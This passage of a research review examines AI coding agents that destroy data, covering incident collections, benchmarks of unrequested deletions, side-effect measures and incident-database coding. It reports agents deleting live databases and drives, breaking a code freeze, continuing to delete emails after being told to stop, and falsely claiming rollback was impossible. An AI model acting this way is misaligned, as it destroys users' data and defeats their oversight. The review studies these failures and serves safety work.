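A destructive operation here means a command that permanently deletes data, code or system files without authorisation. The researchers separately recorded each incident's consequences and found data loss in 170 incidents (31.1%). This is more than the number of destructive operations, presumably because agents can also lose data by overwriting or corrupting it.

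Al Hasan and Biswas rate 326 of the incidents as high or critical in severity. Their five-point scale is modeled on the one security specialists use for software vulnerabilities. The top score is for immediate, irreversible harm, and the next is for severe failures that take a lot of manual work to repair. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on the issues they used to check their labeling.

But "high or critical" covers much more than destruction. Examples for the top score include a $2,400 bill for an oversized cloud database, and examples for the next score down include a forged Git history. The researchers also screened out bugs with no operational impact, which partly explains the high share of severe cases. Annotators could judge the damage only from what users had written, often in anger.

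Over 65% of the incidents happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. These tasks may be unusually risky, or they may simply be what people most often ask agents to do. The reports alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Adding the two collections together would probably count many events twice, because both rely heavily on GitHub issues about some of the same products. They do show that the cases in the press are a small selection. Wang and colleagues, who required better sources for each case, counted only 32 incidents of data loss outside tests and demonstrations.

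### Controlled tests

Al Hasan and Biswas also reviewed 185 research papers published between 2020 and 2025 and found none that dealt with destructive operations, as they define the term. Three benchmarks from 2026 have begun to fill this gap. None of them involves an attacker, and all three count actions that the user didn't request, many of which destroy nothing.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* contains about 7,400 short tasks in three families, drawn from 115 real software projects. In code generation, the agent completes a function. In file management, it deletes a file or moves a function to another file. In system interaction, it runs or tests a function. The researchers tested three open-source agents (smolagents, OpenHands and Agno), each with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B. They also tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

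The researchers scored eleven kinds of misbehaviour, including invalid code, unrequested changes and wasted computing power. To detect deletions, a program compared the project's files before and after each run and flagged the run if any original file was missing and no one had asked for its removal. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the ten combinations of agent and model.

| Task family | Created unrequested files | Changed unrelated files | Deleted files without a request |
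|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 0–10.3% | 0–3.2% | 0–0.5% |
| File management | 0–6.5% | 0–21.5% | 3.5–24% |
| System interaction | 2.5–79% | 0–30% | 0–3.5% |

When asked to run or test a function, Claude Code left behind test scripts and drafts in 79% of tasks. In those same runs, it never deleted a file it should have kept. Saying that it exceeded its instructions in 79% of these tasks would be accurate but would mislead readers about the danger, because stray test files are easy to remove.

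The deletions in file management are more serious. In one type of task, the researchers planted a file from another project in a folder and asked the agent to remove the irrelevant file, without saying which file that was. Some agents skipped the necessary checks and deleted the wrong one, which resembles the wrong-target errors in real incidents. But these tasks asked for deletions or moves, so the rates of 3.5% to 24% don't apply to programming in general.

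An agent that does little has few chances to delete the wrong file, so a low deletion rate isn't always a sign of care. Agno with Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate in file management, at 3.5%, but it failed to complete the task in 70.5% of cases.

The researchers also tested a set of rules and specialised tools that cut smolagents' average misbehaviour rate by 52%, but unrequested deletions fell by only a quarter, from 3.33% to 2.50%. Averages that combine deletions with untidiness can therefore overstate how much a remedy reduces the risk of losing data.

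Qu's *Overeager Coding Agents* focuses more on authorisation. It contains 500 scenarios of 24 types, such as tidying a folder or deploying an application, and each has forbidden actions built in. In one, the user asks the agent to clean up a folder containing two junk files, some project files, and `.env.old`, which holds the only copy of the passwords for the live system. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. In the example shown, three of four products deleted the passwords.

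A run counts as overeager if the agent makes a forbidden change or reads something sensitive without permission. In about 7,500 runs with approval prompts disabled, the rate averaged 10.8% and ranged from 0.2% to 27.7% depending on the product and model. Two people checked 50 of the runs and agreed with only 19 of the 25 that the automatic scoring had flagged. Most of the scoring mistakes came from one type of scenario, where a rule fired on an empty folder.

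Most of the scenario types, such as exposing personal data, weakening security settings and collecting passwords, have little to do with destroying things. Two types are close to the cases in this report. The results below come from a repeat of the main test.

| Scenario type | Claude Code (25 runs) | OpenHands (50 runs) | Codex CLI (75 runs) | Gemini CLI (125 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data destruction | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 12.8% |
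| Excessive clean-up | 8.0% | 20.0% | 9.3% | 36.0% |

There are too few runs to rank the products. An agent that destroyed data in one run out of ten would have about a 7% chance of destroying none in 25 runs. Claude Code's results also appear to come from a single model, GLM-4.6, which is not an Anthropic model. The difference between the two rows is more informative, since every product did worse when the task itself was to tidy up.

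Claude Code's overeager rate rose by 17.1 percentage points when its instructions no longer stated what it was authorised to do, but that result came from 76 hand-picked scenarios. In the main test on the full benchmark, where many other features of the scenarios also varied, the same model's rate differed by only 2.6 points between the least and most explicit limits.

In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to provoke the same behaviour more effectively. Their system chooses scenarios from a pool of 1,000 and uses more of the kinds that have already provoked it. It also adds small pressures to each task, in the request or in the files. In 10,000 runs with four agents and five models, 19.51% counted as overeager, with rates from 4.8% to 57.2%.

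SNARE's definition is broad. It counts every forbidden action in the scenario and any unrequested file that the agent adds or removes. The 19.51% therefore counts an agent that leaves a scratch file behind the same as one that deletes a password backup. The researchers call this figure an elicitation rate, which measures how often their system can provoke overreach, and warn that it isn't how often overreach happens in normal use.

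The effect of the method is easiest to see with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both studies ran in the same two products:

| Product running Claude Sonnet 4.6 | *Overeager Coding Agents* | *SNARE* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands looks far safer than Claude Code in one study and far worse in the other. Qu and colleagues suggest that the wider definition and the choice of scenarios both raised the rates. The definition probably contributed more for OpenHands, because SNARE's success rate did not rise as it learned which scenarios worked, and SWE-MISBEHAVIOR found that OpenHands can leave many extra files behind. The results differ too much for either figure to guide a choice of product.

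Across the tests, agents rarely deleted things they weren't asked to delete when writing code, but did so fairly often when cleaning up or moving files. The tests' headline claims are broader than these results support. Most of the models tested are from 2025 or early 2026, so current ones may do better.

### Developers' own measurements

If a user edits a file while an agent is working on the same project, the agent may find changes it didn't make and undo them. OpenAI has trained its models to avoid this. Its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the safety report released with the model in February 2026, says that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions in this situation. It also warns that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can lead to dangerous commands.

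To correct this, OpenAI trained the model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits during the task, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. It then ran a new test of destructive actions, on which a higher score is better. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.2-Codex 0.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex 0.88.

The improvement is substantial, but the training rewarded almost exactly what the test measures, so the result may be weaker evidence about other ways of losing data, such as using the wrong database address. Even if the remaining 0.12 means that the model failed in 12% of the test cases, that isn't an estimate of how often it fails in ordinary use, because OpenAI designed those cases to make failure likely.

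OpenAI reports that its newer flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions in realistic browsing and office work. According to Tenten, a site for developers, the rate of unintended behaviour in OpenAI's internal computer-use test was 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra. Auto-Review, an automatic check on the agent's actions, lowered the rates to 4.3% for Sol and 1.8% for Astra, preventing most of Sol's failures but only about a quarter of Astra's.

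The harmful actions OpenAI describes include unauthorised transactions and excessive access as well as data loss, so the 2.4% probably isn't a rate of destructive actions alone. The figure also comes from OpenAI's own assessment of a product it sells.

Anthropic's published tests of auto mode measure a different quantity. The classifier's 17% miss rate, for example, is a share of actions that Anthropic already knew were bad. To turn it into a rate of harm, one would also need to know how often agents attempt such actions:

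harmful actions that run = harmful actions attempted × share that the safeguards miss

A classifier that misses 17% of harmful actions gives excellent protection if agents attempt one in every million commands, but it lets through about 17 in every 10,000 commands if they attempt one in every hundred.

### From a tiny rate to many losses

A very low rate of destruction per action can still produce many losses, because agents take so many actions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study by Baumann and colleagues of 6,000 coding sessions that contained more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session. If one tool call in a million destroyed something the user wanted to keep, and people ran a million sessions a day, there would be about 59 such losses a day. The loss rate and the number of daily sessions are invented for illustration.

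expected losses per day = 1,000,000 sessions × 59 calls × 1/1,000,000 = 59

If agents got one call in a million wrong, they would cause over 21,000 losses a year. Only about one session in 17,000 would go wrong, so almost no user would have had an agent delete anything important.

The risk also accumulates for each person. A developer who runs five sessions on each of 250 working days makes about 74,000 tool calls a year. If each call has the same independent chance *p* of causing a loss, the chance of at least one loss in *n* calls is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For this developer, that would be about 7% over one year and slightly more than half over ten.

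The risk isn't spread evenly, as Wang and colleagues found with their rebuilt incidents. This uneven spread changes the developer's 7% but not the expected total of 59 losses a day. The daily risk may be almost zero for someone who keeps test and live data apart and large for someone with a shared database.

Rates this low are hard to measure. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* analyses 20,574 real sessions, which is a large sample for this field. At the invented rate, a sample of that size would contain about 1.2 losses on average and would have a 30% chance of containing none. Researchers would need a far larger sample for a reasonably precise estimate, and they would still have to recognise each loss.

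### The missing denominator

There seems to be no published figure for losses per agent session in ordinary use. Calculating one requires counts of both losses and sessions from the same group of users, and hardly anyone can collect both.

The collections of reports cover only losses, and not all of them. The filesystem study confirmed 158 incidents over about two years, whereas the hypothetical rate above would produce that many in three days. Perhaps the real rate is much lower, or nearly all losses go unreported, or both.

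Studies of real sessions do record how many sessions took place, but they tend to measure something more frequent than data loss. *SWE-chat* (2026), for example, finds that users push back after about 46% of their prompts. A user might object because the agent deleted a folder or because they dislike a variable name, so this figure is almost no help in estimating how often agents destroy data. The easiest sessions for researchers to obtain also come from public code repositories. People who keep their work there already have a copy of it and probably lose less than someone like Lemkin.

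The companies that sell agents are better placed to measure how common these actions are, since they can count sessions and, depending on their privacy rules, see many of the commands. But a log that contains `rm -r old_data` doesn't show whether the user wanted the folder deleted or had another copy. The user may discover the mistake a week later, outside any session. A company could ask a random sample of users whether they had lost anything, but it may be reluctant to collect evidence against its own product.

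Destructive actions might be easier to count if filesystems held back an agent's changes until the user accepted them. Zhong and colleagues built such a filesystem, YoloFS, and tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In 8 of these, the agent noticed the damage and undid it, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. If a widely used product worked this way, its developer could divide the number of deletions users rejected by the number of sessions. This rate would leave out losses in databases and other remote services, where some of the worst have occurred, but it would be the first based on what users wanted to keep.

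## Do these incidents fit the definitions of side effects and unsafe exploration?

By AI safety researchers' definitions, some of the reported incidents are side effects, others are failures of robustness, and none is clearly unsafe exploration. These definitions depend on why the system did the damage as well as what it damaged. They are therefore narrower than everyday usage, in which a user might reasonably call any drive wiped by an agent a side effect.

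### The 2016 definitions

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper focuses mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. The designer chooses the objective function, the rule that sets the reward. The paper defines an accident as a case in which the designer had a task in mind but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results".

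A negative side effect arises when an agent's objective covers only the task. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer could penalize breaking the vase, but there are too many other breakable things to list.

In unsafe exploration, the system has the right objective but does harm while learning how its surroundings work. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. In distributional shift, the system also has the right objective, but conditions differ from those in training and it acts as if they were the same. For example, a robot might clean an office with harsh materials meant for factories.

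Scalable oversight concerns objectives that are impractical to check often. The cleaning robot should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. It could ask people whether they had lost anything, but it can't ask about every object it picks up.

A coding agent receives no reward while it tidies a folder, so these definitions need some translation. The nearest equivalent to an objective is the text the agent works from, which includes the user's request, the project's rules and the system prompt. The idea of a side effect still makes sense, because a request to fix a login page usually doesn't mention the customer database. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives a computing example, an agent that should remove a virus without deleting files unnecessarily, and notes that side effects can occur after training has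 ended.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) offers a test for telling these problems apart. In its small grid games, the agent sees a reward, R, but not the performance function, R*, which measures what the designer wants. The agent has a robustness problem if it does badly even when R and R* are identical, and the designer has a specification problem if they differ.

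Their side-effects game has a box between the agent and its goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the game, this route gives a reward of 45 but a performance score of 35, while a small detour gives 43 on both. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore trap the box, so this is a specification problem.

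In the safe-exploration game, a robot on an island breaks if it enters the water, so it must stay out of the water even while learning. Leike and colleagues count this as a robustness problem because the robot's reward function (R) is identical to the function used to evaluate its performance (R*).

In 2018, Ortega, Maini and colleagues at DeepMind used a third category, assurance, alongside specification and robustness. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) summarises assurance as understanding a system and keeping control of it, for instance by being able to turn it off safely. CSET, the research centre that developed one of the AIID coding schemes, defines robustness as staying within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings.

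The same damage can fall into more than one category. Amodei and colleagues use a broken vase to illustrate side effects, while *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* uses one to illustrate a lack of robustness. In the second example, a robotic vacuum has never encountered a vase in training and hasn't learned that it is fragile.

This suggests testing an agent incident by asking whether the agent would still have run the command if it had known exactly what the command would do. If so, and nothing in its instructions ruled that out, the specification was incomplete. If not, the agent misunderstood the situation, which is closer to a robustness problem.

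### Relative reachability

A definition in words doesn't say how large a side effect is. Krakovna and colleagues measure it by the situations an agent can no longer bring about. Their measure, relative reachability, is:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state of the world, and s′ is the baseline state it is compared with. S is the set of all possible states, |S| is their number, and x stands for each state in turn. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s, and this R is unrelated to the reward in the grid games. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x in any number of steps and 0 if it can't. The "max" ensures that only losses of reachability count. The penalty is then the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can't reach now.

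For example, an agent might have a folder of four files that it can only keep or delete. Each file is either present or absent, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible sets of files, including the empty one. With all four files present, the agent can reach every set by deleting files. If it permanently deletes one file, it can reach only the 8 sets that lack that file. The penalty is the share of sets it can no longer reach, which is 8/16 = 0.5.

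| What the agent does | Sets still reachable | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 0 |
| Deletes one file that has a working backup | 16 | 0 |
| Deletes one file permanently | 8 | 0.5 |
| Deletes two files permanently | 4 | 0.75 |
| Deletes all four permanently | 1 | 0.94 |

On this measure, the Replit deletion scores about 0, apart from any work done since the last checkpoint, because the rollback restored the database. The Antigravity deletion scores close to 1, because attempts to recover the drive largely failed. Deleting only the cache, as Antigravity was supposed to do, would have scored 0, because programs can recreate a cache.

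The ranking looks odd if the main concern is disobedience. The Replit agent broke an explicit order but gets almost no penalty, because relative reachability measures only lost options.

The measure also distinguishes poorly between large losses. In this example, permanently deleting k files gives a penalty of 1 − (1/2)ᵏ, however many files there were to begin with. Deleting ten files gives a penalty of about 0.999, nearly the same as deleting a whole drive. The penalty is also the same whether the agent deletes a scratch file or the only copy of a password. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which would help with both problems.

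The discounted version also penalizes slow recovery, because a state's reachability shrinks with each step needed to get to it. With the discount of 0.99 that Krakovna and colleagues used in their experiments, the penalty in the four-file example is about 0.05 if a deleted file takes ten steps to restore and about 0.31 if it takes a hundred. This version better reflects a case like DataTalks.Club, whose database was missing for about a day.

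Relative reachability is also hard to apply to that case, because it depends on what the agent could bring about, and only AWS's support staff could see the surviving snapshot. If asking them for help counts as one of the agent's possible actions, the database was recoverable. If not, the penalty stays high even though the owner got his data back.

The choice of baseline also matters, because comparing the present with the starting state penalises an agent for other people's changes as well as its own. In one of the study's games, this led the agent to take a sushi dish off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. On a shared drive, such an agent would have a reason to undo a colleague's deletions, much as OpenAI's Codex models sometimes undid their users' edits. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that step.

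### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure side effects by the goals an agent can no longer achieve, whereas relative reachability uses the states it can no longer reach. They reason that a designer can correct a bad objective later, but the correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what the new objective requires. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue many different goals, even ones it has no reason to pursue now.

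penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

In these formulas, s is the current state, a is the action the agent is considering, and ∅ means doing nothing. Each i is an auxiliary goal, an extra goal used only to measure the agent's options. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent would achieve goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as it could. R(s, a) is the reward for the actual task. The scale, which is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), turns the penalty into a proportion, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

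In the four-file example, suppose each file has one auxiliary goal, worth 1 while the file exists and 0 once it is permanently deleted. Deleting one file gives a penalty of 1 on a scale of 4, or 0.25. At the study's default λ of 0.67, an agent that earns 1 point for its task but deletes a file along the way would be left with about 0.83. With these goals, the penalty grows in proportion to the number of files deleted, while the relative reachability penalty flattens out.

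Real designers wouldn't know which goals to list, but Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough to prevent the side effect in one of their games. They penalise gains in ability as well as losses, because otherwise an agent could disable its off switch and become better able to achieve almost any goal without being penalised.

### Deletions the user wanted

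Both measures give the same penalty whether or not the user wanted the file deleted. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs even though that is as irreversible as breaking a vase.

Their solution is to subtract the penalty from the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward − β × d

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a user asks an agent to shred an old bank statement, which earns 1 point and carries a penalty of 0.5β. If β is 1, shredding the file scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent shreds it. If β is 3, shredding scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the agent scores higher by doing nothing. Deleting a signed lease that only looks like a duplicate earns no points, so the agent scores higher by keeping it whenever β is positive.

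Setting the penalty too high makes an agent useless. In Turner and colleagues' games, agents with λ above 1 never went to the goal.

Qu avoids the problem by defining an out-of-scope action in terms of permission. An action is overeager if the user's request neither explicitly nor implicitly authorises it, and it either changes something or reads something sensitive. Shredding the bank statement was authorised, so it doesn't count, even though it is permanent. But this definition doesn't account for how much the user lost.

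An agent's action has a destructive side effect if somebody loses something that is hard to recover and the user did not authorise the loss, either explicitly or by implication. The definition is weakest on implied authorisation, because a user who asks an agent to clean up a folder authorises some deletions without specifying which ones.

An agent couldn't calculate relative reachability on a real computer. The exact method compares every pair of states, and a folder of 30 files has more than a billion possible states even if each file can only be present or missing. Newer work therefore rates individual tool calls. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes reversibility classes for agents' actions, and *POLAR* (2026) scores each tool call by how well later actions could reverse it. In POLAR, an action with an exact inverse keeps its full score. An action that can only be compensated for, such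 as a cancelled booking followed by a refund, gets a reduced score. An action that is reversible only under certain conditions keeps its score while those conditions hold, and an irreversible action gets 0.

A deletion through Railway's website would have kept its score on such a scale because the owner had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API would have scored 0. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces this line of work back to relative reachability but notes that researchers studying language-model agents have mostly addressed the question in evaluations.

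### PocketOS and Replit

PocketOS is the best example of a side effect among the reported cases. The agent was working in staging, and the live volume was unrelated to its task. Its instructions also seem to have left the kind of gap that Amodei and colleagues describe. The rule against destructive Git commands, for example, didn't cover Railway.

Amodei and colleagues also anticipate the problem with the access token. They suggest that a cleaning robot shouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. An agent with a token that can delete live data poses a similar risk.

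The fit isn't perfect, because the agent later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. If so, it misjudged the situation, and a robustness failure caused the side effect.

The Replit deletion resembles a side effect in its outcome, since the live records were probably unrelated to whatever the agent was trying to fix. But side effects usually happen because someone forgot to rule out the harm, and Lemkin had ordered a freeze. Because his instruction matched what he wanted, the deletion counts as a robustness problem under Leike and colleagues' test. Al Hasan and Biswas include a similar case in which an agent was told "Do NOT modify any existing code" but changed core configuration files, causing a boot failure.

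*Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaviour by coding agents, classifies ignored user constraints as "specification drift", but these aren't specification problems in DeepMind's sense, because the specification was fine and the agent departed from it.

Lemkin's instruction was clear, but the specification may still have been at fault in the model's training. The developer's objective was incomplete if it rewarded finishing tasks and didn't penalise breaking a code freeze enough. This is plausible, since OpenAI found it worthwhile to reward its Codex models for leaving users' edits alone. But outsiders can't check whether this happened with the models that Replit used.

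The Replit case is even harder to classify because the command history is missing. If the agent only ran a routine test, it probably misjudged its environment rather than knowingly breaking the code freeze.

### Gemini CLI and other misjudgements

The Gemini CLI incident is a clearer example of a robustness failure. Gupta asked the agent to move the files that it lost, and that request implied that they should arrive intact. The specification wasn't missing anything, and the agent failed at the task itself. Readers still dispute which command went wrong, but the agent evidently misjudged what was on the disk.

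This doesn't make the incident a case of distributional shift. Moving files on Windows is an ordinary task, and nobody outside Google knows how much of it was in Gemini's training data.

Antigravity fits both definitions. The loss of the rest of the drive was a side effect because those files had nothing to do with the cache, but the immediate mistake seems to have been a wrong path. The Cursor deletions and the junctions case follow the same pattern. Insisting on one label would be a mistake, because "side effect" mainly describes what the agent damaged, while "robustness" describes how it went wrong.

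*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* draws a similar distinction in its tests. Some agents acted without reading the files their work depended on, which is closer to a robustness problem, while others did more than the task required, which is closer to a side effect. Agents made unintended changes to a function's body in up to 59.33% of coding tasks. In up to 53% of system tasks, they altered the environment, for example by installing packages or running `git checkout`, which can discard uncommitted changes.

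Among the warnings that Wang and colleagues tested, a note stating the hazard and its consequence prevented nearly all the harm by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that its failures came mostly from misunderstanding the situation. The note helped the other models less, so better information would not always have been enough for them.

Two cases are more about oversight than about side effects or unsafe exploration. The OpenClaw assistant kept deleting emails after Yue told it to stop, which is a loss of control and belongs under assurance. The case also resembles the problem of the wrapper and the phone, because only Yue knew which of her emails mattered and she couldn't answer a question about each one. At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev approved `terraform destroy` because the agent's reasoning sounded sensible.

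Raji and Dobbe (2024) found something similar in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* when they applied the 2016 definitions to real accidents. US investigators named the driver's overreliance on automation as one of the key causes of a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. Raji and Dobbe argue that technical categories miss such causes because they focus on the objective and the algorithm. Their criticism also applies to PocketOS, where the token and Railway's interface contributed to the loss.

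| Case | Was the harm outside the task? | Did the instructions fail to rule it out? | Did the agent misjudge the situation? | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Yes | Partly | Yes, by its own account | Side effect |
| Replit | Probably | No, there was a freeze | Unknown | Broken instruction |
| Gemini CLI | No | No | Yes | Robustness failure |
| Antigravity | Yes | Unknown | Probably | Side effect and robustness failure |
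| DataTalks.Club | Yes | No, the user asked to delete only duplicates | Apparently | Robustness and oversight failure |
| OpenClaw | No | No, the user told it to stop | Unknown | Oversight failure |

### Was it unsafe exploration?

The PocketOS incident seems to fit only part of the definition of unsafe exploration. Amodei and colleagues describe exploration as taking actions "whose consequences the agent doesn't understand well", which matches the agent's remark that it had guessed. But they also say that the agent explores to learn about its environment, and that this happens during the learning process. The PocketOS agent was apparently trying to fix a credential problem, not to find out what a deletion would do, and no one was training the model at the time.

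Most of the literature supports this strict reading. Leike and colleagues refer to an "initial learning period", and Turner and colleagues associate safe reinforcement learning with mistakes made during training. The review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) finds that researchers study unsafe exploration mainly in reinforcement learning.

There is also a good reason for the restriction: exploration means accepting some risk now to gain knowledge the system can use later, and a deployed model usually retains nothing from one user's incident that would help the next user. If the term didn't require this kind of learning, "unsafe exploration" would mean little more than acting on incomplete information, which describes a large share of all mistakes. Under the strict reading, none of the cases in the table count as unsafe exploration, though an agent that deleted someone's real files while its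 developer was training it would.

The best argument for a broader reading is that an agent learns during a session, even though the underlying model stays the same. The agent typically starts with little knowledge of the user's computer and finds out more by running commands and reading the output. Leike and colleagues worry that a system can't predict the consequences of its actions while it is still learning about its environment, and this applies to an agent in an unfamiliar project.

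The remedies for unsafe exploration also apply well to coding agents. Amodei and colleagues recommend practising in simulation, exploring only where mistakes are recoverable, and checking risky actions with a person. Staging databases, sandboxes and permission prompts serve much the same purposes. The paper also warns that an agent may take too many actions for people to check, which is roughly what has happened with permission prompts. It gives the example that buying a book about tigers is a safer way to learn about them than buying a tiger. Reading documentation is a similarly safe way to learn what a command does, but the PocketOS agent, by its own account, sent the deletion request without having read Railway's documentation.

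Raji and Dobbe provide a precedent for the broader reading. They discuss the Tesla crash and a fatal 2018 Uber crash under safe exploration, because both companies were using public roads to gather data for their driving systems. Their reading still requires learning, but it also counts learning by the company. Applied to coding agents, it could cover almost any new product whose maker uses failures to improve it, including Replit's.

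The number of incidents that fit the broad reading depends on how uncertain the agent had to be. If the agent only had to fail to understand the consequences, then PocketOS, Gemini CLI, Antigravity and DataTalks.Club probably all fit, and the term adds little to "robustness failure". If the agent had to know it was taking a chance, only PocketOS fits, and the evidence for that is a confession that may not be accurate. Better evidence will be hard to find, because the agents in the harmful sessions that Wang and colleagues examined never named the hazard beforehand.

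The strict reading is therefore more useful for classifying incidents. But it also matters whether the agent checked what a command would do before running it, which the broad reading highlights. An incident record could state this separately, without implying that the agent was exploring.

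## How have the public incident databases coded them?

The databases have mostly coded these actions as malfunctions in which somebody lost property. Five records of these cases in the AI Incident Database (AIID) have codes from the MIT taxonomy, and the codes are the same in all five. In the OECD's monitor, seven of the eight explanations contain the word "malfunction" or "malfunctioned". A reader can usually learn what the agent did from a record's written description, but can't filter for it by code.

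### The MIT codes

The Replit deletion is the subject of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*. A machine assigned its MIT codes:

- **Subdomain:** 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", within the domain for AI system safety, failures and limitations.
- **Entity:** AI. This field is for whatever the sources present as the main cause.
- **Timing:** post-deployment, meaning after the system's release.
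- **Intent:** unintentional. This field separates expected from unexpected outcomes of pursuing a goal.

The AI Incident Database has the same codes for Antigravity and PocketOS. It also has them for *Incident 1442* (2026), which covers the Kiro outage, and *Incident 1441*, which covers a loss of family photos in February 2026. The venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. By his account, it deleted a folder with about 15 years of photos, which Apple's support staff later helped him recover.

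Five other records had no MIT codes in mid-2026. Two concern OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Users began accusing the model of deleting files soon after its release in July. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer reports losing most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a clean-up task. A second agent, reviewing the work, reportedly filled in the wrong value for `$HOME` (the terminal's name for that directory) and ran a command that deletes a folder and its contents.

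The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* resembles the version of the Replit incident that Wang and colleagues built. Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, wanted sample data for local testing. The agent ran the project's tests and then a clean-up, which emptied the live table of users because the project's test settings contained the live database's address. The same model never wiped the records in Wang and colleagues' few sessions.

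| AIID record | Case | MIT codes | Deployer, according to AIID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1152 | Replit | 7.3, AI, unintentional | Replit |
| 1178 | Gemini CLI | None in June 2026 | Google |
| 1424 | DataTalks.Club | None in June 2026 | Alexey Grigorev |
| 1433 | Antigravity | 7.3, AI, unintentional | Google; later also the user |
| 1441 | Cowork and the photos | 7.3, AI, unintentional | Nick Davidov |
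| 1442 | Kiro | 7.3, AI, unintentional | Amazon Web Services |
| 1469 | PocketOS | 7.3, AI, unintentional | PocketOS and Jer Crane |
| 1542 | OpenClaw | None in September 2026 | Summer Yue |
| 1671 | GPT-5.6 Sol, home directory | None in September 2026 | Matt Shumer |
| 1672 | GPT-5.6 Sol, live database | None in September 2026 | Bruno Lemos |

The missing codes may just be late. The Kiro record also had no codes when the AI Incident Database first published it, with one news report attached. But the wait can be long. The Gemini CLI record still had no codes about eleven months after Gupta lost his files.

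### Would another MIT code fit better?

The MIT taxonomy uses code 7.3 for systems that fail to perform reliably or effectively as conditions vary. The Antigravity incident fits this code well, because a tool that can clear a cache but wipes a drive when it gets a path wrong is unreliable.

The main alternative is 7.1, for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. It includes acting against a user's wishes, so it could cover an agent that breaks a code freeze. It also covers deception and attempts to gain power. None of the deletions is good evidence that the agent had a goal of its own. Even the PocketOS agent, which searched for a token, seems to have been trying to fix the credential problem in its task.

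Choosing 7.1 would also require knowing whether the agent understood that it was breaking a rule. The public evidence doesn't settle this for either PocketOS or Replit, so 7.3 is the safer choice.

However, if the Gemini CLI record gets the usual code, filtering by that code won't distinguish an agent that failed at its task from one that damaged something outside its task, as the PocketOS agent did.

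Other domains in the taxonomy partly fit some cases. The human-computer interaction domain would suit the DataTalks.Club case, in which Grigorev trusted the agent's reasoning. The misinformation domain would suit the Replit agent's false claim that rollback was impossible. But the Replit record has only one subdomain, and no single subdomain covers all of the deletion, the violated code freeze, the invented data and the bad advice.

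The intent code comes surprisingly close to the idea of a side effect. Unfortunately, it fits nearly every other accident just as well.

AIID codes the entity in the Kiro outage as "AI", although its description of the incident includes Amazon's claim of user error. Four of the five attached reports are by news outlets or a blogger and connect the outage with Kiro, while the fifth is Amazon's rebuttal. The code is a fair summary of how the press presented the cause, but it isn't a finding about whether Amazon was right.

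### The older AIID schemes

An early version of CSET had a field for whether a failure was one of specification, robustness or assurance, the categories that DeepMind's researchers used. Based on the analysis in the previous section, PocketOS would probably go under specification, Replit under robustness and OpenClaw under assurance. This field wouldn't identify deletions either, but it would separate PocketOS from Replit, which now have identical codes.

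The autonomy judgement in the current CSET scheme could distinguish Grigorev's approved command from a deletion that no one saw in advance, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had the wrong address or had ignored an order.

GMF includes a list of technical failures and lets annotators mark a cause as only potential. That option would suit the Gemini CLI case, because an annotator could include Gupta's theory about the missing folder without endorsing it.

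Annotators did not apply CSET or GMF, the schemes best able to describe a cause, to any of these cases. Five of the records are classified under the MIT taxonomy alone, and the other five have no classification. CSET and GMF are probably missing because people have to read the reports and make judgements to apply them, whereas a machine can add the MIT codes.

### The OECD's monitor

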